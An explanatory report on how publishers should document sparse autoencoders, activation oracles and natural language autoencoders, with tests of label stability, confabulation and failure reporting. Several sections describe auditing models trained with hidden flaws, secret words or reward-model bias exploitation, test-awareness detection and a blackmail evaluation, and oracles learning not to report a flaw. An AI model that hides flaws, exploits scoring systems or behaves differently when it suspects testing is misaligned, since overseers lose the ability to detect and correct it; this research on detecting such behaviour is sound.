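An ICC of 1 means that every feature keeps its score when the procedure changes. When the ICC is near 0, a feature's score is almost no help in predicting what it would score next time. Estimates can fall slightly below 0. The researchers tried four scoring methods. In *simulation*, the scorer predicts how active the feature is on each token. In *detection*, it picks out the passages that activate the feature, and in *fuzzing*, it judges whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the feature. The fourth method, *purity*, was also highly sensitive to the draw. Each cell below gives the ICC for Pythia-160M, then for Apertus-8B.

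| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the passages | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 |
| Random draw of passages | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 |
| Explainer model | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 |
| Wording of the label | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 |

Some of the effect of changing the source is legitimate, since a feature for computer code has little to respond to on Wikipedia. That reason doesn't apply to differences between random draws from the same source. Yet for simulation on Pythia, the draw accounted for 59% of the variance in scores, while the type of SAE accounted for less than 7%. Across all methods and both models, the type of SAE never accounted for more than 11%.

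This is consistent with the small noise figure for interpretability in Chanin's audit, because SAEBench averages over 1,000 features. If each feature's score varied by 0.13 from run to run, the average would vary by only about 0.004. The average for an SAE can be stable even when the ranking of its features is mostly luck. In van der Ben and colleagues' tests, the ten features with the best detection scores in one draw overlapped with the best ten in another about as much as chance would predict. This noise is a much bigger problem for users who pick features by their label scores than for those who compare averages.

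Van der Ben and colleagues ask publishers to report the source of the passages, how they chose the examples, the number of draws, the explainer's name and version, and at least one measure of stability. They treat an ICC below 0.5 as a warning. Their checklist has no entry for the scorer, which was the same Gemini model throughout their experiments. A publisher should also report the scorer's version and the full prompts, because nobody else can repeat the test without them.

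### Scores that don't depend on the label

A scorer can sometimes find the answer without using the label. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia, a website with labels and example passages for public SAEs. For 500 GPT-2 features, the most active token was exactly in the middle of 91.3% of the activating passages. A rule that answered "yes" whenever the middle token was marked had a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for language models that read the labels.

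Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the site's code. The rule scored 0.880 even when the marks in the non-activating passages were placed at random. There was no sign that the language models had used the shortcut, though very few passages could have revealed it. A score of 0.838 is still poor evidence for a label if a rule that ignores the label scores higher.

One check that takes little work is to shuffle the labels among the features and rerun the test. Chen did this with natural passages that had no telltale middle token. One scorer's predictions correlated with the real activity at 0.331 when it had the right labels and at 0.013 when it had shuffled ones. The gap is good evidence that the labels contain real information, and a publisher should report both numbers.

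A label can also fit every example that activates a feature and still mislead users, because the feature may not activate on similar text. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had a language model write new passages similar to the ones that activate a feature. Of 1,347 features with interpretability scores of at least 0.9, 82 activated on at most half of their new passages, and 23 on at most a fifth. Poor imitations don't explain this, since human raters judged 79% of a sample of the passages that failed to activate their feature indistinguishable from the originals, close to the 83% for real examples.

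Larger SAEs did worse on average. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) reports a related failure in TopK SAEs, where rewording a passage without changing its meaning can turn off a feature, especially a rare one. This matters if someone uses a feature labelled "harmful requests" to detect such requests, because a request may be harmful even when the feature doesn't activate. The publisher of such a label should state how often the feature activates on new examples of what the label describes.

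### What better labels can do

Labels also affect how useful an SAE appears. In *steering*, a researcher forces a feature to be active so that the model writes about the feature's topic. On AxBench, a steering benchmark from 2025, SAEs did worse than simple alternatives. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that this was partly due to the labels and to how the researchers chose the features.

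They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". For each tag, they looked for a feature of Google's SAEs for Gemma 2 9B that was active mainly in posts with that tag. They kept the 50 best matches that passed their other filters, forced each feature to be active while the model followed ordinary instructions, and had GPT-4o rate the replies.

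With these labels, steering came close to AxBench's result for LoRA and matched it on several forums. Steering with 100 random features and Neuronpedia's labels did about as poorly as in the original benchmark. Asking the model to mention the topic still worked better than steering.

The comparison with LoRA is weaker evidence than it appears. Jørgensen and Hansen set the steering strength separately for each feature, whereas AxBench used one setting for all. Prompting also did better with the new labels than with the old ones, so the topics may have been easier, and LoRA might have done better on them too. The experiment is good evidence that some carefully chosen SAE features control what a model writes about, but not that a typical feature does.

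A feature that closely matches a real one may still have no causal effect. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) found that 9% of matched features had no causal effect in an excellent sparse autoencoder, and up to 77% had none in a degraded one. If a publisher offers labels for steering, the record should include a steering test.

The record for a set of labels should also identify the exact SAE file they describe and who or what wrote them. "Stack Exchange tags, matched to features by software" and "GPT-4o mini, with the following prompt" are both adequate descriptions of the source. The publisher should mark any labels that people corrected.

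### Three SAE cards

The cards of three public SAE repositories contain very different amounts of this information.

| Information | Google DeepMind's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it* | *OLMo-3-7B-Think Sparse Autoencoders* | pratikdoshi's *sparse-autoencoders-1* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Yes, with one contradictory line | Yes | No |
| Training text | No | Yes, with the number of activations | No |
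| L0 | Target range, with the exact value in a separate file | Yes | No |
| Reconstruction | No | Final training error | No |
| Loss recovered | No | No | No |
| Dead features | No | No | No |
| Results from other seeds or random baselines | No | No | No |
| Feature labels | Refers users to Neuronpedia | States that there are none | No |
| Limitations | No | Yes | No |

Google's card is most helpful for choosing an SAE. It recommends dictionaries of 64,000 or 256,000 features and the "medium" L0 for most purposes, and it names a person to contact. But it has no test results, so users can't see how much accuracy they would lose with a smaller dictionary or a lower L0.

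The OLMo card reports a reconstruction error for each of seven SAEs. At layer 23, doubling the number of active features from 64 to 128 lowered the error only from 0.344 to 0.330, which users need to know when choosing between the two SAEs. The publisher calls the figure "normalized MSE" (mean squared error) but doesn't define the normalisation. If it means division by the variance, the two SAEs explain about 66% and 67% of the variance.

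The reported errors were measured during training, not on held-out data. This is less serious than usual because training used each activation only once, but a test on other text would still be better. After export, the publisher checked only that the released weights of the layer 31 SAE matched the originals and that 256 activations produced finite numbers, which tests the packaging rather than the SAE. The training set of about 20 million activations is small compared with those in Ghosh and colleagues' experiments, so users should be cautious about treating individual features as reproducible.

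pratikdoshi's README is 316 bytes long. Under the title *SAEs for use with the SAELens library*, it lists one SAE, `blocks.0.hook_mlp_out`, and a few lines of loading code with a placeholder where the SAE's name should go. The placeholder suggests that software wrote the file. The name at least reveals the layer and the place within it, and the SAELens configuration file probably names the base model, but the README gives no indication of whether the SAE works.

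Computing time doesn't explain the missing figures in any of the three cards. SAEBench's basic test, which includes L0 and loss recovered, takes about nine minutes on a consumer GPU for an SAE with 16,000 features on Gemma 2 2B.

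## Reporting how well a text explainer works

Nobody has a dataset of activations with known meanings, so text explainers have to learn from other tasks. Activation oracles learn by answering questions about the text an activation came from, and natural language autoencoders (NLAs) learn by rebuilding the activation. Both write fluent text even when they are wrong, and neither training method directly checks whether their claims about the model's reasoning are true.

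### How an activation oracle learns

An activation oracle usually starts as a copy of the model under study. Anthropic trained its oracles on three kinds of task:

- **Hidden instructions.** The model under study has a system prompt, such as one telling it to act like a pirate. The oracle sees only activations and answers questions about how the model will behave. Another model, which can read the prompt, writes the correct answers.
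- **Yes-or-no questions.** These come from seven existing classification tasks, such as whether a text is positive.
- **Nearby words.** The oracle predicts the text just before or after the token that an activation came from.

The third task needs no labels, so researchers can produce as many examples as they like. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* (Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) reports that the task accounts for about 600,000 of roughly a million training examples.

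Anthropic tested the oracles on four auditing tasks, such as finding a secret word, and they matched or beat the best earlier method on three. The audited models were fine-tuned, but the oracles had been trained using activations from only the original models. Anthropic also warned that an oracle might make inferences that the model has not made. For example, if a model represents several facts about a user but not that the user is Irish, the oracle might infer this and report it as the model's conclusion.

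### How an NLA learns

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their NLAs in two stages. In the first, Claude Opus 4.5 read the beginning of a text and listed the features a language model would probably use to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learned to write this list from the activation, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the list. After this stage, the pair typically explained 30–40% of the variance in activations.

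The second stage repeats four steps:

1. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of one activation.
2. The reconstructor turns each description into a vector.
3. Each description earns a reward, which is higher the closer its vector is to the original activation.
4. The software adjusts the verbalizer towards the descriptions with higher rewards, and adjusts the reconstructor to reduce its error.

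This raised the variance explained to 60–80%. It took 1.5 days on 16 graphics processors for Gemma 3 27B. The first stage makes the text readable. In some early runs without it, the text became garbled while the score went up.

A user inserts an activation into a fixed prompt and gets a description of up to about 500 tokens. The prompt contains no question, which the researchers consider an advantage. An oracle that is asked whether the model thinks the user is Russian can produce a plausible answer from the question alone.

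### Why a good score doesn't make a sentence true

A false clause in a description can score as well as a true one, because the reconstructor uses the text only to locate the activation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) gives the example of a description with two clauses. The first mentions hedging vocabulary, which is enough to locate the activation, and the second explains what the model is doing. Replacing the second clause with a false one, such as a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, changes the score only to the extent that the new words move the rebuilt vector.

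Training can improve the score while making the text worse. *Qwen3-1.7B Natural Language Autoencoder*, by AlexWortega, reports that in most runs the verbalizer fell back on a template with openings such as "Immediate semantic expectations". With the standard reward, the variance explained still rose from 0.353 to 0.40. A different reward, which required each description to fit its own activation better than others in the batch, avoided the template and reached 0.382. This is one developer's work on a small model, but it shows why a publisher should include a random sample of descriptions with the score.

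The evidence on false claims is mixed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a substantial rate of false claims about the text, and the rate stayed roughly flat during training. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) reran the method on three open models and found that false claims became more common as reconstruction improved. Neither result supports treating a higher reconstruction score as evidence of fewer false claims.

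The reconstructor can help somewhat in checking individual claims. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims one at a time, deleting true claims made the reconstruction worse than deleting false ones did. The difference was clear only on average, so they call the reconstructor a weak check on any single claim.

### Tests of the released Qwen3 oracles

Jakkli and colleagues tried the public oracles for Qwen3 on tasks closer to real safety work. They mostly used the 32-billion-parameter model and found four problems.

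A language model judged 49.4% of the oracle's answers to be generic. A typical answer was that the model it was explaining was uncertain about its calculations, which is true for most maths problems.

The oracle sometimes invented its answers. When the model was given a puzzle about how many ice cubes are left in a hot frying pan, the oracle reported that the model was unsure about the number of fish in a pond and was considering the number of eggs laid by two hens. In another test, the oracle had to predict the model's answer to an arithmetic problem just before the model gave it without written reasoning. The oracle kept giving numbers such as 10 and 12, whether the true answer was 138 or −8,369.

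An oracle trained to predict nearby words can often answer a question by recovering those words, which the researchers call *text inversion*. To test for it, they took 15 cases in which the oracle had correctly explained why the model was about to reconsider its answer. They then changed the earlier reasoning but kept the tokens at the tested position the same. The oracle updated its explanation correctly in eight cases, each time repeating a word that appeared just before that position.

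The oracle is itself a version of Qwen3, so it knows much of what Qwen3 knows and can answer some questions without reading the activations. When the researchers asked it whether Qwen3 was hiding information about three topics that are censored in China, it detected the censorship in five of nine attempts with activations and in seven of nine without them. A correct answer on such a topic is therefore not evidence that the oracle read the activations.

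The test with missing information is the most carefully controlled. The researchers wrote 25 pairs of problems, one complete and one lacking a key fact, and found 54 neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to", that fit both. The oracle received activations for the same phrase after each version of the problem. Its answer about whether information was missing was the same for both versions in 53 of the 54 cases. When nothing was missing, it still reported missing information 59% of the time.

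This shows that the oracle's answers were unreliable, but not that it overlooked something in the activations, because the model may not have represented the missing fact at those words. A probe trained on the same activations could have distinguished these explanations. The researchers did train a probe for another task, detecting answers the model had changed to please the user. The probe had an AUC of 0.77 and the oracle 0.60, but they measured the probe on its own training data, so the true gap is probably smaller.

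The oracles did better on tasks close to their training. When the researchers added a faint "pirate" direction to the model's activations, the oracle mentioned the sea and adventure before the model's text visibly changed. Given four possible reasons for a change of approach, the oracle chose correctly 66% of the time, compared with 47% for a language model given only the text, a difference of about three answers on 15 questions.

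### The improved oracles and AObench

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026), which shares an author with the earlier tests, reports an attempt to fix these problems. The largest improvement came from new training questions. A language model split a piece of the model's written reasoning in two and wrote a question about the second part, choosing questions that would be hard to answer from the words of the first part but might be answerable from its activations. The researchers also trained on text the model had written itself, supplied activations from five layers instead of one, and inserted them more strongly.

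The results come from AObench, a new set of 11 tests. One gives the oracle the same tokens from different contexts and checks whether its answers differ. Others cover invention, vagueness, secret words and hidden numbers. On a scale where 0 is chance, the average score rose from 0.244 to 0.435, and the new questions alone raised it to 0.310.

The score for avoiding invention rose from 68.8% to 84.6%. This score averages four tests, including naming the problem's subject and predicting a number, so it isn't the percentage of answers free of invented details. The score for specific answers rose from 0.076 to 0.205, which is still low. Bauer and colleagues call the gains in capability marginal and report that the oracles still hallucinate frequently.

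They also argue that some of the earlier failures came from how researchers scored the answers. Qwen-based oracles tend to answer "No" to everything. On one test of whether the model was flattering the user, the original oracle had an accuracy of 0.50 but an AUC of 0.83, because the probability it gave to "Yes" still tended to be higher when "Yes" was correct. A publisher should report both figures, and a user who needs yes-or-no answers also needs a threshold, as with a probe. This explanation doesn't fully settle the dispute, because Jakkli and colleagues had already reported an AUC, which a bias towards "No" would lower only if they calculated it from the final answers instead of the probabilities.

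An oracle's score also depends on how many activations it receives. On a task about why the model changes its mind, the original oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 with one activation and 2.10 with the last 50. A score is hard to interpret unless the publisher states that number.

Bauer and colleagues recommend asking the same question several times and keeping an answer only if most attempts agree. In the secret-word test, the oracle was right 46.6% of the time. When at least eight of ten attempts had to agree, it answered only 19.4% of the cases but got 94.3% of those right. This check removes random guesses but not consistent mistakes, so an oracle that answers "10" to every arithmetic problem would still pass.

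### Starting from a model that already has the flaw

Researchers normally train an oracle from a clean model and use the oracle to examine a version of that model with a known flaw. An auditor may have no clean version, because a flaw can arise gradually or during the original training. In a study posted on the forum LessWrong, Fornasiere, Menon and colleagues tested what happens when the oracle is trained from a model that already has the flaw.

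The experiments used small OLMo 2 models from an earlier study by the same researchers, trained to favour Italian food or to be fixated on military submarines. The researchers trained one oracle from an Italian-food model, one from a submarine model and one from a model with neither flaw. Each oracle then examined models with both flaws, trained in seven ways. The Italian-food oracle was consistently worse than the other two at detecting the food preference, but it detected the submarine fixation about as well as the oracle from the unflawed model. The submarine oracle showed the reverse pattern. Tests with Gemma 2 9B models that hide a secret word gave similar results.

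The researchers suggest that the oracle learns to ignore the flaw. If a preference for Italian food affects every activation in training, but no correct answer ever mentions it, the oracle does best by leaving it out. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) offers some support from oracles that had become bad at reporting one particular concept. For every concept tested, switching off some of the middle layers of an oracle's adapter made it more likely to name that concept. The oracle could apparently still read the concept but had learned not to report it.

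Fornasiere and colleagues acknowledge that they studied the worst case, in which the starting model fully shows the flaw. Even then, a flawed starting model doesn't always prevent detection. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started an NLA from the model trained to exploit supposed biases in AI scoring systems. According to Anthropic, an AI auditor found the model's motive in 12–15% of attempts with that NLA, compared with less than 3% without it.

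The verbalizer began as a copy of the flawed model, so it had also learned about those biases from the invented documents and could have mentioned them from memory. This doesn't matter much to an auditor who wants to know what the model has learned, but it weakens the evidence that a particular activation contained the idea.

The publisher should name the explainer's starting model and revision separately from the model it describes, even when they are the same. The record should also name the source of the example descriptions used to train the explainer. For example, AlexWortega used DeepSeek V3, and kameshkanna trained a replica on descriptions from kitft's explainer, so the replica could have picked up any habitual errors in them. If the publisher recommends the explainer for audits, the record should include a test in which the starting model already has the flaw being audited for.

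### How the NLA's developers tested it

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues couldn't check directly whether Claude believed it was being tested, so they checked whether the explanations changed when that belief should change. They compared explanations from tests with those from real use, strengthened or weakened the model's internal signal for being tested, and rewrote test prompts to be more realistic. Signs of suspicion in the explanations generally changed in the expected direction, though some of the differences from rewriting the prompts were within noise.

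The measure flags a transcript if any of 50 explanations mentions a test. In real coding sessions, it flagged two of 50 transcripts, both conversations about designing tests. It flagged more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those 10 evaluations Claude never mentioned a test in its reply.

Such rates depend heavily on the number of explanations per transcript. If an explainer wrongly mentioned a test in one explanation out of 1,000, about 5% of transcripts with 50 explanations each would have at least one false mention. The researchers call the rule arbitrary and recommend using the rates only for comparisons. The measure can also undercount suspicion. In a test of whether Claude would resort to blackmail, it found less suspicion than Claude expressed openly.

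The researchers also tested whether an explanation describes something that affects the model's output. Claude was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", and the explanation mentioned a rabbit. They changed the rabbit to a mouse in the explanation, used the reconstructor to turn the original and edited explanations into vectors, and added the difference to Claude's activation. Claude then wrote a line ending in "mouse" or "house" about half the time. This is good evidence about the planned rhyme, but it doesn't validate the rest of the explanation.

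Another test looked for hidden codes that only the reconstructor could understand. Paraphrasing the descriptions, translating them into French or changing the order of their points lowered the reconstruction score only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words. This test needs only a language model to rewrite the text, so small publishers can run it.

What an explainer finds can depend on the layer it is trained on. In the audit of the biased model, an NLA trained on a layer just before the middle of the model mentioned the scoring systems, but one trained on a layer two thirds of the way through did not. A publisher should list every layer tried, including those where the explainer found nothing.

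The researchers also warn that the verbalizer might infer things the activation doesn't contain, and that it may be unable to put some information into words, such as the trigger for a backdoor. They say that explaining every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens is too expensive to be practical. They advise reading explanations for themes, which are right more often than details, and giving more weight to claims that recur across several tokens.

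### Three scores that can't be ranked

The cards for three public NLAs for Qwen2.5 models each give a single headline score. kitft reports 0.752, anicka reports 0.508, and andyx10, in *Natural Language Autoencoder (NLA)*, reports 0.242.

| | kitft | anicka | andyx10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.752 | 0.508 | 0.242 |
| Measure | Variance explained | Cosine after subtracting each layer's average | "Content fidelity", not defined |
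| Test data | Same sources as the training data: chats and web pages | 286 held-out texts | Not stated |
| Layer | 20 | Average of six layers | 18 |
| Base model | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct |

kitft's explainer may well be the best of the three, but these numbers don't establish that. Cosine similarity and variance explained are different quantities, even when all vectors have length 1. For two such vectors *u* and *v*,

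‖*u* − *v*‖² = ‖*u*‖² + ‖*v*‖² − 2*u*·*v* = 2 − 2cos

A cosine of 0.8 therefore means a squared error of 0.4. Variance explained also depends on the variance of the activations, which for vectors of length 1 is 1 minus the squared length of their average. If the average has length 0.6, the variance is 0.64 and the variance explained is 1 − 0.4/0.64, or 0.375. If the average has length 0.2, the variance is 0.96 and the same cosine gives a variance explained of 0.583.

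This makes andyx10's undefined figure of 0.242 impossible to interpret. If it is variance explained, the explainer does somewhat better than always guessing the average activation. If it is an ordinary cosine, the squared error is 1.516. With a variance of 0.64, that would be more than twice the error from guessing the average. The card does show the explainer's weakness in other ways. For example, it includes a question about Dallas for which the explainer mentions Japan, a recipe and a type of beer.

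Subtracting the average, or *centring*, can change a cosine greatly. If the original activation is (10, 1), the rebuilt one is (10, −1) and the average is (10, 0), the ordinary cosine is 0.98. After centring, the vectors are (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions, so the cosine is −1. Centring removes what all activations at a layer have in common, so anicka's measure is stricter than an ordinary cosine.

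Even the two explainers for the same model are hard to compare. At layer 20, anicka's centred cosine is 0.615. If every text had that cosine, the variance explained could be at most 0.615², or about 0.38, well below kitft's 0.752. But an unknown part of this gap comes from differences between the tests, because kitft tested on the kind of data used in training, while anicka used held-out texts and only the last token of each prompt.

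Scores for kitft's explainer alone vary almost as much. Its own card gives 0.752. On the card for a Phi-4 explainer, anicka gives it 0.769 and warns against a direct comparison. AlexWortega gives about 0.375 for Anthropic's released Qwen2.5-7B explainer, using a "mean-norm" version of variance explained.

ceselder, in *Gemma-4-26B-A4B NLA*, reports that the mean-norm version gives a score about ten percentage points *higher* than the original paper's. By that account, kitft's explainer should score above 0.752 on it. The two publishers may be using one name for different calculations, or one of the figures may be wrong.

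A publisher can prevent most of this confusion by giving the formula, the average squared error and the variance used as the baseline. Reporting how well the reconstructor does with reference descriptions also helps. In ceselder's test, the reconstructor explained 58.1% of the variance from Claude's descriptions and at most 55.5% from the verbalizer's, so better descriptions of the same kind would have improved the score only a little. However, the main test used just 20 prompts, and the card gives an error of about five percentage points. Ranking explainers requires running them on the same held-out activations with the same code.

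### The controls to report

*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026), the conference version of the Qwen3 tests, recommends two standard checks for oracles: testing them on tasks that can't be solved from nearby text, and running them without activations. A full record for either type of explainer needs the following.

| Control | What the publisher does | What it can reveal |
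|---|---|---|
| Text-only baseline | Gives a language model the source text and the same question, but no activations | The explainer adds nothing to reading the text |
| No activations | Runs the explainer with the activations left out | The explainer answers from its own knowledge or from the question |
| Shuffled activations | Supplies activations from a different text | The output isn't specific to the activation |
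| Known-answer cases | Tests cases where the right answer is certain, including "nothing" | Missed facts and false alarms |
| Invented claims | Checks each claim against the source text | How often the details are false |

A text-only baseline should see as much text as the activations could reflect. In Jakkli and colleagues' test of why the model changes its mind, a language model got none of 181 cases right when it saw only the words at the tested position, and 51 right when it also saw the user's prompt. Bauer and colleagues trained a model the same way as an oracle but gave it the preceding text instead of activations. It performed about as well as the oracle, though they do not consider this early result strong evidence. An oracle that only matches this baseline could still show that a particular activation contains some information, but reading the text would be a simpler way to monitor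 a model.

Random noise is too easy a baseline to use in place of shuffled activations, because an explainer can beat it just by describing what all activations from a layer have in common. In *Exploring generalization in NLAs*, kameshkanna's explainer beat noise even at the three layers where its descriptions were no more specific than those of unrelated texts.

Known-answer cases are easiest to make with artificial text. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) fills the slots of a fixed story or marketplace scene, so software can work out the true content of each activation without a judge. Models trained to have a flaw also provide known answers, but Jakkli and colleagues suspect these cases are unusually easy because the training may add a strong signal to every activation. Some cases should therefore come from ordinary use.

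A publisher reporting how often an explainer invents claims needs to state whether the rate is per claim or per explanation, because the two can differ greatly. If 30% of claims are false and each explanation contains six independent claims, 88% of explanations contain at least one false claim. The publisher should also give separate rates for themes, names and exact details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a language model to extract and judge the claims, and it sometimes put them in the wrong category, so people should check a sample by hand.

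These rates cover only claims about the text. A claim such as "the model suspects a test" can't be checked against the text, and claims of this kind may be false more or less often than those that can. Checking them requires evidence from outside the explainer. For example, when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, the explanations mentioned Russian long before the reply began. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then searched the training data and found prompts that had been translated into English but still had replies in the original language.

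## Recording failure cases and correcting them after release

Only about one model card in six covers limitations, and even then the description can be too vague to act on. For example, "may be less reliable on some inputs" is true of every probe. Users need to know which inputs cause failures, how often, and what to do about them.

### What a failure report contains

Suppose the card for an invented deception probe lists this limitation:

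> The probe may give inaccurate results on creative writing.

A usable version would be:

> Version 1.2 of the probe often flags honest replies that quote a lying character. For example, "The butler swore he had been asleep all night" scores 0.83 but should score below the threshold of 0.7. The probe flagged 92 of 400 randomly sampled honest replies with quoted dialogue (23%), compared with 4 of 400 without quoted dialogue (1%). We drew the sample after a user reported a false alarm on a short story. We recommend that a person read every flagged reply when the probe is used on fiction. Version 1.3 does not fix this problem.

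The example input lets users check whether they are seeing the same failure, and the comparison shows that quoted dialogue is the problem. Users can't interpret the failure rate without also knowing how the publisher found the failure. If a tester had written 1,000 prompts to fool the probe and 30 had worked, the 3% rate would reflect the tester's skill as much as the probe's quality.

A failure report should name the cause if the publisher knows it. For example, "fails on long documents" is more helpful if the publisher adds that the probe averages its score over all tokens, because users can then expect the same trouble with long conversations. In a neighbouring field, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) links common failures to choices that researchers leave unstated. Methods in that field score how much each part of an input contributed to a prediction, and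 the scores depend on choices such as the reference input used for comparison.

Before reporting a failure, users should run the published worked example. If their output doesn't match, the artifact is probably connected to the base model incorrectly. If it does match, they should send the input that caused the failure, the revisions of the artifact and base model, the layer, the numerical precision and the software version.

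### Random samples instead of showcases

Publishers tend to display examples that worked. If an explainer describes only 5% of activations well, a publisher who looks through 200 descriptions will still find about ten good ones, enough to fill a card. The examples would be genuine, but readers would think the explainer works better than it does. Striking failures can mislead people too. The Qwen3 oracle turned a puzzle about ice cubes into one about fish, but that one answer doesn't show how often the oracle invents things.

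The publisher should draw a random sample before looking at any outputs and publish all of it. If 20 of 50 randomly sampled descriptions are wrong, the true error rate on inputs like those sampled is probably between 28% and 54%. The publisher should also set the random seed by a stated rule, such as using the first digits of the artifact's hash, so that nobody can redraw the sample until it looks good.

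A random sample of 50 inputs has a 92% chance of including a failure that affects 5% of inputs, but only a 5% chance of including one that affects one input in 1,000. Finding rare failures takes a deliberate search, and the publisher should list those cases separately because they can't be used to estimate a failure rate. For an SAE, the passages that activate a feature most strongly are also favorable examples, so the sample should include weaker activations.

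### Three studies of the same networks

Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* that the field needs an organised way to check findings after publication. Their main example is a dispute about small networks trained to combine permutations, or reorderings, of five objects.

In *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), Chughtai, Chan and Nanda concluded that the networks represent each reordering as a matrix and multiply the matrices. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), Stander, Yu and colleagues recreated the experiment and concluded instead that the networks sort reorderings into sets, such as all those with a particular object in a particular position, and use the sets to rule out wrong answers. They wrote that it is "incredibly difficult" to be confident in one's conclusions even in such a simple setting.

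Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both earlier papers had correctly described individual neurons but missed structure in how the neurons work together. To test an explanation, the researchers turned it into a program that guarantees a minimum accuracy for a network without trying every combination of inputs. The program based on their own explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of 100 networks and took about a third of the time needed to try them all. The program based on Stander and colleagues' explanation gave no guarantee for any network. The researchers caution that this is weak evidence against that explanation, because the result also depends on choices made in turning the explanation into a program.

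Stander and colleagues tested their explanation by changing parts of the networks and observing the effect. Wu and colleagues repeated those tests on a network that the explanation could not fit and got qualitatively similar results. Because the tests can give such results even when the explanation is wrong, they provide little support for it.

Wu and colleagues also documented their own failures well. Of the 100 networks, 45 departed from the researchers' explanation in at least one of two ways, which the paper names and defines. In some, a vector that should have been constant varied, and in others some of the expected pairs of vectors were missing. The researchers report finding these problems by investigating networks for which they couldn't get a good guarantee. Someone applying the explanation to a new network therefore knows what to check.

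Lan and colleagues write that this third study reconciled the other two. But Wu and colleagues call their work "a step towards" unifying the explanations and say they understand only about half the networks. Lan and colleagues also blame inconsistent methods, although all three teams used the same task and network design. Their example still shows why corrections need to reach readers, since someone who reads only the first paper won't learn that later researchers found its explanation incomplete.

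### Checks and continuous review

Lan and colleagues list common pitfalls in interpretability research and a check for each. These are the most relevant to artifacts:

| Pitfall | Recommended check |
|---|---|
| Hand-picked examples | Test on random or complete data and report negative cases |
| An explanation that fails on wider data | Try altered inputs and held-out data from other sources |
| No sanity check | Run the method on random models or scrambled labels and confirm that results get worse |
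| Correlation mistaken for cause | Change the activations and measure the effect |
| An SAE feature that misses cases of its concept | Measure the share of real cases in which it is active |
| Features that vary between training runs | Train several SAEs and see which features reappear |
| Human motives read into a model | Describe what a component does instead of telling a story about it |

An invented audit in the paper shows why repeating an experiment isn't enough. Researchers claim to have found the parts of a medical model that decide whether a patient's symptoms are urgent. The auditors reproduce the main plots but notice that the researchers measured only the probability of the answer "urgent". When the auditors compare "urgent" with "not urgent", several of the parts have little effect or the opposite effect.

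This can happen when both answers become more likely together. Suppose activating a component raises the probability of "urgent" from 20% to 30% and that of "not urgent" from 40% to 60%, while all other answers become less likely. "Not urgent" is still twice as likely as "urgent", so the component hasn't moved the model towards either answer over the other.

Lan and colleagues propose a public platform for results that don't fit in a paper, such as failed replications, partial results and criticisms. Many of these are now in forum threads and chat servers. In one LessWrong comment, for example, a researcher retested a well-known finding with a different method and found only a fraction of the original effect. The platform's users would gradually turn recurring lessons into guidelines.

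The researchers also want software to trace each claim to the evidence behind it, down to a particular plot or assumption. If any of that evidence turned out to be wrong, the software would mark the claim as doubtful and alert everyone following it. For example, the claim "the model suspected a test" might depend on one revision of an explainer, its layer setting and a measurement of how often the explainer invents things.

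The platform has no users yet, and the researchers acknowledge that it needs users to work. They also accept that no map of a claim's evidence will be complete. But people who use an artifact can already adopt the simplest part by recording which file revisions each of their findings depends on.

### Evidence that reporting rules work

Lan and colleagues base their case partly on precedents from other fields. MIAME, published in 2001, lists what biologists should report about microarray experiments, which measure the activity of many genes at once. It resembles the part of an artifact's record that covers the layer and scaling. GRADE, used in medicine, rates the certainty of a body of evidence from very low to high, based on factors such as bias, imprecision and disagreement between studies. It is closer to an auditor's judgement of how much to trust a result.

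Journals adopted MIAME quickly. Oliver (2003), in *On the MIAME Standards and Central Repositories of Microarray Data*, announced that one genomics journal would require it, except for studies that used a microarray only as a first screen. By 2009 most scientific journals required it, according to Brazma (2009), in *Minimum Information About a Microarray Experiment (MIAME)*.

*Who Shares?* (Piwowar, 2011) examined 11,603 microarray papers and found that the proportion with data in one of two main databases also rose, from under 5% in 2001 to 30–35% in 2007–2009. Sharing was more common in journals with strong data-sharing policies, though this doesn't prove that the policies caused the difference.

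Shared data can still be hard to use. In *Repeatability of published microarray gene expression analyses*, analysts tried to reproduce one table or figure from each of 18 papers published in 2005–2006. They succeeded with two, partly succeeded with six and failed with ten, mainly because the data weren't available. According to *MiMiR*, most microarray databases called themselves MIAME-compliant because they could store the required information, but researchers often didn't have to supply it. *The systematic assessment of completeness of public metadata accompanying omics studies* (Huang, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2025) checked 253 studies of genes and related molecules for basic facts such as age, sex and tissue type. Only 11.5% supplied them all, though reporting had improved substantially after 2018.

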